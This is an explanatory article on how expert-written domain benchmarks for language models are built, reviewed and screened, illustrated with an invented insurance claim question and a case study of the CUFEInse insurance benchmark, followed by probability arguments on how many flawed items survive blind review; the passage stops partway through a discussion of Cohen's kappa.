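# Expert-written domain benchmarks for large language models: how questions are written, blind-reviewed and screened for compliance

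## What an expert-written domain benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A domain benchmark covers one professional field, such as insurance, medicine, law or finance. People who work or teach in the field write the questions for an expert-written benchmark, and other practitioners review them. Some projects also ask regulatory specialists to check the questions against the law.

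*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some wider ability. An insurer that tests a model on 400 questions wants to know whether the model can handle claims, and the questions are a proxy for that. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

### Items, keys, graders and scores

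A benchmark is made up of items, each consisting of a question, an answer key and, if the author supplies one, a worked solution. The answer key is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. Models receive only the question. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of images from biology laboratories, withholds the keys and uses them only for grading. The grader, which compares a model's answer with the key, may be a short program, a second language model or a person.

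Different kinds of item need different graders. For multiple-choice items, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses the simplest rule: 1 point if the model selects all and only the correct option, 0 otherwise. Written answers take more work. Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026), in *JFinBench*, a benchmark built from Japanese finance certification exams, have a judging model accept any short answer that is mathematically or legally equivalent to the key. A form with dozens of blanks earns the fraction of blanks that match, and an essay earns the fraction of the key's main points that it covers. Each item therefore ends with a number *s* between 0 and 1, and the score over *n* items is the mean:

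score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

The overall score can change considerably with how topics are weighted. Suppose a benchmark has 300 items on insurance theory and 100 on claims, and a model gets 90% of the theory items and 50% of the claims items right. Its score is 80% (320 out of 400) if all items are pooled, but 70% if the two topics are weighted equally. Sugiura and colleagues weight their six exams equally. They also run each model three times and report the average, because a model's answers vary between attempts.

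### Why builders turn to specialists

A company choosing between two models learns almost nothing from a general test once both score close to full marks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score the test seems to allow. The best-known example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects that draws on school examinations and admission tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) counts MMLU as saturated and notes that recent reports on leading models often leave it out, but cautions that a developer may omit a score because of cost or positioning.

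Professional exams can serve as a replacement in some fields, since specialists wrote them and official keys exist. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) notes that MedQA takes its questions from American and Chinese medical licensing exams, but that many practice-based occupations have no such exam. Published exams may also be part of the web text that developers use for training, and a model can then repeat an answer it has memorised. Bean and colleagues warn benchmark builders about reusing exams in this way. Old exams also test rules that legislators have since repealed. Sugiura and colleagues therefore use only 2026 exams, all held after each model's training data reportedly ends, though they concede that these end dates are self-declared and guarantee nothing.

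*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) lists four skills that one person rarely has. A domain expert knows what "correct" means in the field, a machine-learning engineer turns that knowledge into a scoring rule, a statistician draws a representative set of questions, and a developer keeps the test running. Only the domain expert can settle the answers in the key, such as whether an insurer owes money on a disputed claim. The arrangement is weakest here, because the engineer and the statistician are in no position to notice the expert's errors, which stay in the key unless a second specialist checks it.

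### One claim question, from syllabus to screening

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) built the insurance benchmark CUFEInse in four stages: industry research, expert question setting, cross-review and sensitivity review (*Design, Results and Industry Implications*). More generally, builders choose what to test, write the questions, have other specialists review them, and screen them for compliance. An invented question with a fictional claimant, insurer and statute can illustrate these steps.

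Choosing what to test starts with a syllabus, a written list of the topics a benchmark should cover and the share of items for each. For insurance claims, *InsClaimBench* (2026) suggests a natural division into four topics: whether the contract and the claimant qualify, what event caused the loss, whether the policy covers or excludes it, and how much is due. Suppose the syllabus gives 5% of a 400-item benchmark, or 20 items, to non-disclosure, meaning applicants who conceal something the insurer asked about. If the pool holds only 19, the coordinator asks a claims lawyer for one more. Lau and colleagues did much the same, asking experts for more tasks wherever a topic fell below its target share. Without such targets, a benchmark can easily drift towards the topics its writers find easiest, so *BizCompass* (2026), a business benchmark, asks that items represent the overall structure of the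 field.

The lawyer has a particular statute in mind. It allows an insurer to cancel a policy for deliberate non-disclosure within two years of the start of the contract and not after, and an insurer that cancels in time owes none of the sum insured. A contract starts when the insurer accepts the application. Her first draft reads:

> Ms Lin took out a critical illness policy for $300,000 on 10 March 2024. She deliberately left a heart condition off the health questionnaire. The insurer would have refused to insure her had it known. It first learned of the condition in March 2026, when she claimed after a heart attack, and it cancelled the policy on 28 March. How much of the $300,000 must it pay?

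The answer key is $300,000, and the worked solution explains that the two-year limit ran out on 10 March 2026, 18 days before the insurer acted. In most respects this is a careful draft. *InsClaimBench* breaks a disclosure rule into separate judgments about whether the applicant told the truth, whether she concealed the fact on purpose or through gross negligence, whether it would have changed the insurer's decision, and whether the insurer already knew. The draft settles all four. It also presents a case to decide, which makes it stronger than a question that only asks for the time limit. *Xpertbench* (2026) trains its experts to distinguish exam questions from professional tasks in this way. Some benchmark builders would now apply an adversarial filter, which admits an item only if current models answer it wrongly.

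Next comes cross-review, in which specialists other than the author examine the item. A claims manager at another company receives the question without the key, and her answer is $0. The coordinator compares the two answers, sees the conflict and asks her to explain:

> "Took out" could mean the day she signed the application or the day the insurer accepted it, which is often weeks later. I took 10 March as the date she signed. In that case the two years may still have been running on 28 March, and the insurer would owe nothing.

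Neither expert has made a legal mistake. To the lawyer, "took out" meant a contract already in force, and each answer follows from one reasonable reading. The lawyer replaces the first sentence and leaves the rest alone:

> Ms Lin applied for a $300,000 critical illness policy on 10 March 2024, and the insurer accepted her application on 2 April 2024.

The key now changes to $0, because the two years run until 2 April 2026 and the insurer cancelled five days before that. The item is also a better test, because a model must now identify when the contract begins. A model that counts from the application will answer $300,000 and lose the point. If the two experts had not agreed on a repair, the item might have been discarded. *BizCompass* discards any item on which reviewers still disagree after two rounds of discussion. The disagreement rate is the share of items on which reviewing experts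 reject the key or the question.

Compliance screening is a check that items agree with current law and do not expose private, hazardous, copyrighted or otherwise restricted content. A regulatory specialist reads the repaired item and spots a risk. Parliament is debating a bill to cut the limit from two years to one. If it passes, a model trained on newer text may apply the one-year limit, conclude that the insurer's time ran out in April 2025, and answer $300,000. The specialist therefore adds a last line:

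> Apply the insurance law in force on 28 March 2026.

Sugiura and colleagues include such a date in every prompt, for instance "laws in force as of April 1, 2026 apply". The specialist also asks whether the lawyer adapted Ms Lin's case from a real claim file, because the dates and diagnosis together might identify a customer even under a changed name. Using textbooks as sources raises a copyright question. The items in *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) express concepts from published books in new words, since copyright protects the expression of an idea and not the idea itself.

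### What "double-blind" can mean

The claims manager worked without the key. Many benchmark builders would call her review double-blind, but a 2020 study by Lang and Stroup, quoted in Boston College's *Standards Established for Peer-Review Terminology*, concluded that the term has "no standard or widely accepted definition" and that authors who use it often fail to identify who was blind. To clarify the terminology, journal publishers issued a standard in 2023 that replaces "blind" with "anonymized" (GlobalSpec, *Standard Terminology for Peer Review*, 2023) and treats who knows whose identity separately from whom a reviewer communicates with (Science Editor, 2024). In benchmark work, "blind" can mean that names, verdicts or the key are hidden, and each of these guards against a different fault.

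When names are hidden, neither the author nor the reviewer knows who the other is. An editor on The Oxford Comment (2023), a publishing podcast, said that the reviewer then has only the text to go on and no basis for bias. If the claims manager knew that the lawyer had written the standard textbook on insurance contracts, she might well distrust her own answer and accept $300,000. Hiding names prevents this deference to a known author, but it does not stop a reviewer from being influenced by an answer key printed under the question.

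When verdicts are hidden, two reviewers judge the same material without seeing each other's decisions. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, labels agents' actions this way, and *ShiJianBench* (2026), which tests investment advisors, describes its version as "blind, back-to-back". Otherwise, a second reviewer who sees "approved" beside an item may add her own approval without working through the case. Even with hidden verdicts, both reviewers can still skim. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, call the result "lazy consensus" and attribute it to flat payment per item, because a reviewer loses nothing by accepting a doubtful question. They assign each item to two independent reviewers under "double-blind allocation", which could mean hidden names, hidden verdicts or both.

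In blind solving, the reviewer answers the item without seeing the key, and someone then compares the two answers. Lau and colleagues use it for every task, and the claims experts who checked a sample of *InsClaimBench* also worked without the reference answers. Hiding the key prevents the reviewer from anchoring on it. If the claims manager had seen the lawyer's worked solution, she would probably have followed it from 10 March 2024 to 10 March 2026, found the arithmetic correct and approved the item. Without it, she had to pick a starting date herself, which revealed the problem with "took out". Blind solving takes a specialist longer than reading a finished solution, and it cannot expose a mistake that both experts share.

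A builder can combine all these arrangements. Readers cannot tell from the word "double-blind" alone which ones the builder used. Hiding the answer key from reviewers matters most for catching errors in it.

### Flawed items and grader errors

A model may not be at fault when a grader marks its answer wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) count an incorrect answer as a model error only if the question is well posed and the key is correct. They distinguish model errors from defects in the question or key, including a missing assumption that a reader cannot infer, and from grader errors, where a correct answer does not earn its point. Content outside the syllabus is also a defect. In their review manual, Jin and colleagues tell reviewers to return any question that does not match its declared subfield.

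| Fault | Example from Ms Lin's claim |
|---|---|
| Wrong key | The lawyer repairs the question but leaves the old key of $300,000 in place. |
| Ambiguity | "Took out" fits two different dates, which lead to two different answers. |
| Off-syllabus content | The question asks which drug Ms Lin should take after her heart attack. |
| Grader error | The key is "$0", the model answers "nothing", and the program marks it wrong. |

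An item is flawed if its key is wrong, its question is ambiguous or underspecified, or its content is off-syllabus. A grader error can also occur on a sound item, and the remedy is to fix the grader and leave the item unchanged. Ansari and colleagues give an example from physics in which the key for the tension in a rope was (√6/18)*P* and a model answered *P*/(3√6). The grading program gave the answer no credit, although the two expressions are equal.

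These faults distort a score in different ways. An ambiguous item rewards models that happen to pick the author's reading, and *BizCompass* describes such an item as a test of guessing instead of domain knowledge. An off-syllabus item can shift the score towards some other ability even if its key is correct. Wrong keys have the most perverse effect, because they take points from models that answer correctly and give them to models that repeat the author's mistake. Suppose 20 of 400 keys are wrong. A model that answers all 400 questions correctly scores 95%. A weaker model that gets 370 of the 380 sound items right and matches 12 of the wrong keys scores 95.5%, so it ranks higher.

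## A full case: the CUFEInse insurance benchmark

CUFEInse, the benchmark whose four stages Ms Lin's question followed, has 14,430 items. Zhou and three colleagues published it in November 2025 with scores for 11 models. Two of the four work at the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing and two at Zetavision AI Lab. Staff from the university's School of Insurance and its China Institute for Actuarial Science led the work. Actuaries calculate premiums and the reserves that an insurer must hold against future claims. The institute, founded in 2003, is a key research institute under the Ministry of Education, so the question setters were well qualified for at least the theoretical part of the test.

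### The claim to be first

CUFEInse was not the first insurance benchmark, though Zhou and colleagues call it the "world's first" professional benchmark that is "deeply integrated with the insurance knowledge system". *InsQABench* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had already presented three Chinese test sets in January 2025. The first has 990 general questions from real users, with answers by insurance experts. The second has 546 handwritten questions that a model answers by querying a database of insurers and products. The third has 870 questions that Google's Gemini model generated from policy clauses.

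*INSEva* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger test, appeared later in 2025 but still before CUFEInse. It has 38,704 items on eight areas of insurance, from actuarial calculation to customer service. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, took items from past professional exams and had a language model write more from regulatory standards and internal business documents. There are also older candidates for the first insurance benchmark. Chen and colleagues trace the genre back to InsuranceQA, a 2015 collection of questions from the internet. Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2024) also claimed a first with *INS-MMBench*, which has 2,200 multiple-choice questions for models that read images.

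A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend, because university teachers wrote CUFEInse's theory questions to fit the standard curriculum of their discipline, while InsQABench and INSEva mostly collect or convert existing material. But Zhou and colleagues cite none of these earlier insurance benchmarks, so they don't compare their results with INSEva's, although the two tests cover many of the same tasks.

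### From 26 business problems to 14,430 items

The university team started with industry research, working with leading insurers and insurance technology firms to identify 26 frequent business problems. It used these problems to decide which abilities mattered most. Zhou and colleagues give three examples: actuarial pricing, claim disputes, and marketing copy that complies with the rules. They do not name the firms or explain how the 26 problems became the benchmark's 54 subcategories.

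Full-time teachers then sorted the theory of insurance into topics and wrote questions on each, including material from professional certification exams. It is less clear who wrote the other 9,176 items, because Zhou and colleagues mention only an "expert team". They say most of the staff have consulting or practical experience, which would help with claims and underwriting (deciding whether to insure an applicant, and on what terms). But a professor of insurance law is not an obvious choice to write a question about which inputs a premium calculator needs.

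For the cross-review, question setters and industry practitioners independently reviewed the items under a "double-blind" mechanism. The stated purpose was to remove ambiguous and off-syllabus questions, with no mention of wrong answer keys. "Independently" suggests that reviewers did not see each other's verdicts, but nothing in the description suggests that they worked without the answer key. It is unclear whether the setters reviewed their own items or only their colleagues'. Hiding names would matter in this group because the first author, Hua Zhou, is a professor and dean, according to a form from the Central University of Finance and Economics (2025).

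The last step was the sensitivity review, in which a regulatory policy research team checked sensitive content, such as items on compliance and customer privacy, against the latest requirements.

### What one item is worth

The finished items include single-choice, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, short answers, reasoning and planning tasks, questions that require looking something up, and label extraction (such as picking out a disease or product name from a text). They fall into five dimensions, each worth 20 points out of 100, so an item in a dimension with *n* items is worth 20/*n* points on average.

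| Dimension | Subcategories | Items | Average points per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical knowledge | 14 | 5,254 | 0.0038 |
| Industry understanding | 18 | 4,448 | 0.0045 |
| Safety and compliance | 5 | 1,331 | 0.0150 |
| Agent application (recommending products, deciding claims, using tools) | 12 | 2,081 | 0.0096 |
| Logical rigour (calculating benefits, interpreting clauses) | 5 | 1,316 | 0.0152 |

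Zhou and colleagues chose equal weights so that memorised knowledge could not dominate the total. As a result, a flawed item in logical rigour distorts the total about four times as much as one in theory. Twenty wrong answer keys would lower the score of a model with perfect answers by 0.08 points if they were all in theory, and by 0.30 if they were all in logical rigour. A builder with limited reviewing time should therefore spend more of it per item on the two dimensions with the fewest items. The builders also say that they adjusted the number of items per category to reflect its importance in the business, and equal weighting undoes some of that adjustment.

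These are averages because the weights within each dimension are uncertain. Zhou and colleagues describe a "balance for subcategories" but don't give a formula or the number of items in each subcategory. If subcategories count equally within their dimension, each logical rigour subcategory carries 4 points of the total and each theory subcategory carries 1.4. An item in a small subcategory could then count for far more than the table shows.

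### Automatic scoring and the two-expert rule

Every model received the same prompt template, with or without three example questions. Zhou and colleagues do not say which version produced the published ranking. A program scores multiple-choice and true-or-false items by matching the model's answer to the key. For short answers and reasoning tasks, it checks for keywords and a complete line of argument. An actuarial answer, for example, needs a formula, the calculation steps and a result.

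The builders knew that such a program makes mistakes, for instance on the interpretation of complicated clauses. Where its error rate exceeds 5%, two insurance experts mark the answers independently, and the score is the average of their marks. This is a sensible safeguard against grader errors, but averaging hides disagreement between the experts. If one expert gives an answer 100 and the other gives it 0, the model receives 50, which neither expert thought right. Such a split would also be a good reason to suspect that the question is flawed.

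The rule offers little protection against wrong answer keys. If the answer to a multiple-choice item is listed as B in the key but is actually C, the program will mark every B right and every C wrong. Its measured error rate will stay at zero as long as the people checking it also trust the key.

### What the 11 models scored

All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier. In the table, "reasoning" marks the version of a Qwen3 model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Dimension scores are shown to one decimal place.

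| Model | Total | Theory | Industry | Safety | Agent | Rigour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finix-S1 | 89.51 | 85.3 | 92.5 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.11 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.20 | 84.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 | 83.8 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 83.03 | 85.4 | 80.3 | 78.2 | 83.7 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.66 | 79.1 | 82.8 | 73.9 | 85.5 | 92.0 |
| DianJin-R1 | 80.35 | 79.9 | 80.5 | 69.8 | 78.3 | 93.3 |
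| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 80.34 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 65.6 | 82.7 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.87 | 76.6 | 82.4 | 70.8 | 79.9 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4o | 79.71 | 72.4 | 82.3 | 69.3 | 84.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 79.41 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 70.8 | 79.1 | 93.5 |
| Fin-R1 | 71.46 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 67.1 | 66.5 | 82.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that specialised training is the key to a good insurance model. Their evidence comes mostly from one model, Ant Group's Finix-S1, whose developers trained it on insurance business data. The other two specialised models focus on finance in general. DianJin-R1 came sixth and Fin-R1 came last. Fin-R1 is much smaller than the other models, which may explain its result. DianJin-R1 is the same size as Qwen3-32B, a general model, and scored almost the same as the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B.

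The paper's second conclusion, that reasoning improves both theory and logical rigour, holds for the smaller Qwen3 model. With reasoning, the larger one gains 6 points in theory but loses 4.5 in logical rigour. It may reason too long on simple questions, or the scoring program may handle its answers badly. Checking the items that only the version without reasoning got right could reveal grader errors.

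Several models also did poorly on practical tasks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.15 and Gemini 55.09 on identifying disease risks from a medical examination report. Scores for the compliance of marketing copy ranged from 46.83 for Fin-R1 to 83.18 for Finix-S1. Typical failures included promising payment "upon diagnosis" without mentioning the policy's exclusions.

DianJin-R1 ranks above the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B by only 0.01 points, less than the value of one item in logical rigour. Weighting the dimensions by their number of items would put Qwen3-32B ahead, by roughly 81.0 to 80.1, and leave every other position unchanged. Gemini reaches the top tier, which is for scores above 85, by the equivalent of about seven items in logical rigour.

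The totals are repeatable. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports CUFEInse scores for 14 models, seven of which also appear in the table above. For those seven, the two totals differ by at most 0.84 points, and GPT-4o's differ by 0.01. But both sets of scores presumably relied on the same answer keys, so any error in the keys would have affected both.

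Zhu and colleagues at Ant Group also used the benchmark to compare three training schedules for their own models. The schedules scored 88.20, 88.11 and 88.63, and the team preferred the last. Its lead of 0.43 over the first corresponds to about 28 logical rigour items at CUFEInse's weights. A few dozen flawed items could therefore influence how a company trains its next model, as well as which model an insurer buys.

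### Why the actuarial scores need an audit

Most models did badly on actuarial science, a subcategory of theory, with most scoring below 40. Gemini scored 86.06, and no other model passed 80. Qwen3-32B scored 53.79 with reasoning and 37.01 without, GPT-4o scored 29.83, and Fin-R1 scored 15.98. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to a shortage of quantitative insurance material in the training data and a weak grasp of multi-step calculations. Qwen3-32B's large gain from reasoning fits that explanation. But flawed questions or grader errors could also lower the scores, and only an audit could separate these causes.

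Gemini's result limits how much of GPT-4o's low score wrong answer keys can explain. If each item is marked simply right or wrong, Gemini agreed with about 86% of the keys, so at most about 14% are wrong, unless Gemini shares the question setters' mistakes. Wrong keys could then account for at most about 14 of the 70 points GPT-4o lost.

Grader errors are harder to rule out, because they depend on how each model writes. A model that states the correct premium without a formula may lose marks that a wordier model keeps. Fin-R1 scored lower than random guessing would on multiple-choice questions, which is 25 points with four options and 20 with five. Many of the items may have required a written calculation or several correct options, which would make guessing less successful. The program may also have failed to read some of Fin-R1's answers. Zhou and colleagues say they took care over formulas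 and symbols to prevent confusion about format, but they publish no error rate for these items.

INSEva seems to support the finding. Most models scored lowest there on logical reasoning, which includes actuarial science, and the best score in that area was 73.66. But the two benchmarks may not be independent. In a table labelled as INSEva results, Zhu and colleagues give Qwen3-32B an actuarial score of 53.78, almost the same as its CUFEInse score of 53.79. The total beside it, 81.18, is the one they report elsewhere for CUFEInse. The table is most likely mislabelled, but the two tests could also share actuarial items. If they do, Ant Group's role in INSEva might have given Finix-S1 an advantage on CUFEInse too. Neither team mentions sharing items, and the similar task names may just be common insurance terms.

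Other actuarial tests have produced much higher scores. In *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026), language models wrote English questions from an international actuarial syllabus, and a freely downloadable model correctly answered 97 of the 100 hardest multiple-choice questions. *INS-ActBench* (2026) also found strong performance on standardised calculations. These tests used different questions and some newer models, so they do not refute CUFEInse's result, but they make it risky to conclude that language models cannot do actuarial work.

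Schmidt also shows how easily an actuarial question can be flawed. A second model checked each draft for ambiguity, factual errors and missing assumptions, and flagged more than three in five. After one attempt at repair, about 15% still had a flag. Models both wrote and checked these drafts, so the rates are weak evidence about questions written by university teachers. A small audit would provide better evidence. Two actuaries could each solve 100 randomly chosen CUFEInse items blind, then read the model answers that the program rejected. At 20 minutes an item, the solving would take about 67 hours in total. The CUFEInse paper gives a public address for the data and code, so outsiders could also do this audit.

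### The missing numbers

Zhou and colleagues describe every stage of their pipeline, but they leave out the figures that would show how well it worked.

| Not reported | What it would tell a reader |
|---|---|
| Number and specialties of reviewers | Whether enough people, and enough actuaries, checked the items |
| What the blinding hid | Whether reviewers had to find the answer themselves |
| Agreement between reviewers | How often a question or key was open to dispute |
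| Items rejected or changed at each stage | Whether review altered anything |
| Error audit of the finished items | How many flawed items remain |
| Human baseline | Whether a score of 54 is poor or close to what a practising actuary would get |

The number of reviewers matters because the job was so large. At five minutes an item, reading all 14,430 once takes about 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks for one person, and two independent reviews double that. Five minutes is optimistic for an actuarial problem that the reviewer has to solve. Thirty reviewers could have finished a single pass in a week, but five lecturers with classes to teach would have needed six full weeks each and been strongly tempted to skim.

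INSEva discloses more. Ten insurance experts with an average of five years' experience reviewed its open questions and dialogues, and removed examples whose reference answers were not supported by the source material. Their agreement was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when reviewers always agree. However, only about 3,100 of the 38,704 final items are open questions or dialogues. For the multiple-choice and true-or-false items, Chen and colleagues describe only automatic rules and a vote among several language models. The experts also saw the reference answers, so the high kappa shows that they judged those answers alike, not that they would have reached them independently.

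## What probability theory predicts about blind review

CUFEInse does not report how many flawed items its reviewers caught. Probability theory cannot recover that number, but it shows what follows from a given catch rate and which records a builder needs to estimate how many flawed items reviewers missed. Most of the examples below start from 1,000 draft items, and their rates are assumed for illustration.

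### How many flawed items survive two reviews

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 drafts are flawed. Reviewers A and B read every item without seeing each other's verdicts, and the builder discards any item that either of them flags. Each catches 60% of the flawed items and never flags a sound one. A misses 40 flawed items. If B's misses are independent of A's, she misses 40% of those 40, which leaves 16. The final pool has 900 sound items and 16 flawed ones, so about 1.7% of it is flawed. In symbols, with a share *f* of flawed drafts, a catch rate *p* and *k* reviewers:

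share flawed after review = *f*(1 − *p*)ᵏ / [1 − *f* + *f*(1 − *p*)ᵏ]

Independence means that B is just as likely to notice a flaw when A has missed it as when A has caught it. This is rarely true, because some flaws are harder to see than others. In Ms Lin's claim, most reviewers would spot a subtraction error in the dates, but many would read past "took out". Suppose half the flaws are easy, with a 90% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The average is still 60%, and A still misses 40 flaws, but 35 of them are hard, so B catches only 15 of the 40. The 25 survivors make up 2.7% of the final pool, and extra reviewers help much less than the simple formula predicts.

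| Reviewers | Flawed share, all flaws equally hard to spot | Flawed share, half easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, raised this objection to a model that gave every misprint the same chance of detection. Readers spot "adn" far more easily than a misspelling in a long German journal title. Tierney used Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions, to prove that the equal-chance model always underestimates the remaining errors if difficulty varies. With two reviews, the share of flaws that both reviewers miss equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the catch rates, here 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The model's underestimate grows with every further review. In one of Tierney's examples, where readers catch 90% of errors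 on average, 22 times as many errors survive four readings as the equal-chance model predicts.

A builder can also benefit from uneven difficulty by choosing reviewers with different expertise. Suppose A is a lawyer and B an actuary, and the flaws that are hard for one are easy for the other. Each still catches 60% overall, but each flaw escapes both with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so only 7 flawed items survive, or 0.8% of the pool. A second lawyer with the same training would be a worse choice than the actuary, even if she caught the same share of flaws overall.

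The assumed catch rate of 60% per reviewer may be too high. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which software inspections found 57% of defects on average. Those inspections usually involved several people, whereas two independent reviewers who each caught 60% of defects would together find 84%. If two benchmark reviewers together found only 57%, 43 flawed items would remain, or 4.6% of the pool.

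The rule for discarding items also matters. If the builder drops an item only when both reviewers object, 64 flawed items survive and make up 6.6% of the pool, which is worse than using one reviewer alone. Most builders also repair flawed items where they can. The two reviewers flag 84 items in the original example, and if one repair in ten fails, about 8 flawed items return to the pool. The finished 1,000 items would then contain about 24 flawed ones, compared with 16 if every repair worked.

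Reviewers also flag sound items by mistake. Suppose A wrongly flags 5% of them. She then flags 105 items, of which only 60 are flawed. If *t* is the share of flawed items that a reviewer flags and *u* the share of sound items, the total share flagged is *tf* + *u*(1 − *f*). Rearranging gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*f* = (share flagged − *u*) / (*t* − *u*)

For A this is (0.105 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), which recovers the true 10%. A builder can estimate *t* and *u* by having experts check a random sample thoroughly. *SALUS* (2026) does this with samples of 200 tasks to correct the output of an automated auditor. It estimates that about 37% of tasks are faulty in one benchmark for writing database queries and 27% in another. The correction becomes unstable when *t* and *u* are close, because the denominator is then near zero.

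### Estimating what both reviewers missed

The calculations so far start from a known number of flaws, which no builder has. Two blind reviewers make it possible to estimate that number from the overlap between their lists. Suppose A finds 60 flaws, B finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. B found 30 of A's 60, so she seems to catch about half of all flaws. If her 50 are half of the total, there are 100. Together the reviewers found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80, so about 20 remain unseen. With *a* and *b* for the lengths of the two lists and *c* for the overlap:

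total flaws ≈ *ab* / *c*

unseen flaws ≈ (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*) / *c*

Biologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many in a second catch are marked. George Pólya proposed the formula for proofreaders in the mid-1970s, but according to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, a 1949 paper by Deming and Chandra Sekhar already contained it.

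The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. Its standard error in this example is about 8, so there could plausibly be 5 to 35 unseen flaws. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves that the estimate converges on the truth as the number of errors grows, if the proofreaders work independently and each has a constant catch rate. The proof gives only a loose guarantee for a benchmark. With catch rates of 60% and 50%, it guarantees an estimate within 20% of the truth 95% of the time only when there are at least about 25,600 errors. If the reviewers find no flaws in common, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's version, (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*c* + 1) − 1, avoids this and gives 99 in the example.

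Capture-recapture fails if B can see A's verdicts. Suppose B accepts all 60 of A's flags and adds 20 of her own. The pair has again found 80 flaws, but now *a* = 60, *b* = 80 and *c* = 60, so the formula gives a total of 80 and no unseen flaws, even though B's agreement is no evidence that the search was complete. The two reviewers must therefore record their flags before discussing them, and the builder must keep both lists.

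Shared blind spots have a similar effect even when the blinding is perfect. Suppose half of the 100 flaws are easy to find and half are hard. Each reviewer finds 60, and on average 45 of these are the same, because both reviewers find most of the easy ones. The formula then gives an estimated total of 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. Together the reviewers have found 75, so the builder expects 5 more, but 25 remain.

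Other departures from independence push the estimate up. If A checks mostly legal questions and B mostly calculations, their lists will barely overlap, and an overlap of 10 instead of 30 would raise the estimate from 100 to 300. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because reviewers seldom make the same one. Ten false alarms on each list, none shared, would raise it from 100 to 70 × 60 / 30 = 140. Someone therefore has to decide which flags are correct before counting them.

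Software engineers have tested capture-recapture most thoroughly. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its introduction to software inspection to 1992. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from NASA software professionals who had inspected documents with 15 to 29 known defects. It grouped the inspectors into teams of different sizes and compared the estimated number of defects with the true number. The estimates were generally too low, and no version of the method was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the median estimate from one of the better versions was 27% below the true number.

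Two reviewers can still provide useful information if the builder only needs to decide whether to order another review, because even an inaccurate estimate can fall on the correct side of the threshold. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of inspectors in 48 scenarios that varied the inspectors' abilities and the defects. Chapman's version of the estimator led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again.

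Benchmark builders do not seem to have used the method for language-model tests. The most similar work in data checking is *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016), which adapts a technique for estimating the number of species to errors that crowd workers find in data sets. Builders may lack the records the method needs, which must show which items more than one reviewer flagged. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers a less precise method for cases where only the number of flags per reviewer is known. Similar totals do not reveal the overlap. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports error rates of 26.6% from a check that could see the existing answers and 27.3% from one that recomputed them, but the two checks may have flagged mostly the same items or many different ones.

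A more direct option is to have new experts carefully check a random sample of the approved items. This needs no assumption about how the original reviewers' misses were related, though the new experts must not share their blind spots. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that an automatic screen followed by crowd workers put the error rate of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, at 6%. Experts then checked a sample of the photographs that the screen had passed and found about 16% of them mislabelled. Because the passed photographs made up 89% of the set, the estimate rose to nearly 20%.

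### Why high agreement can mean little

Builders more often report how far their reviewers agreed. Suppose two reviewers both accept 93% of items, both reject 3% and split on the other 4%. If the splits fall evenly, the full table is:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 93% | 2% | 95% |
| A rejects | 2% | 3% | 5% |

Raw agreement is 96%, which sounds excellent. But two reviewers who each accepted 95% of items at random would both accept 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% and both reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. They would agree on 90.5% of items without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers actually filled:

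kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

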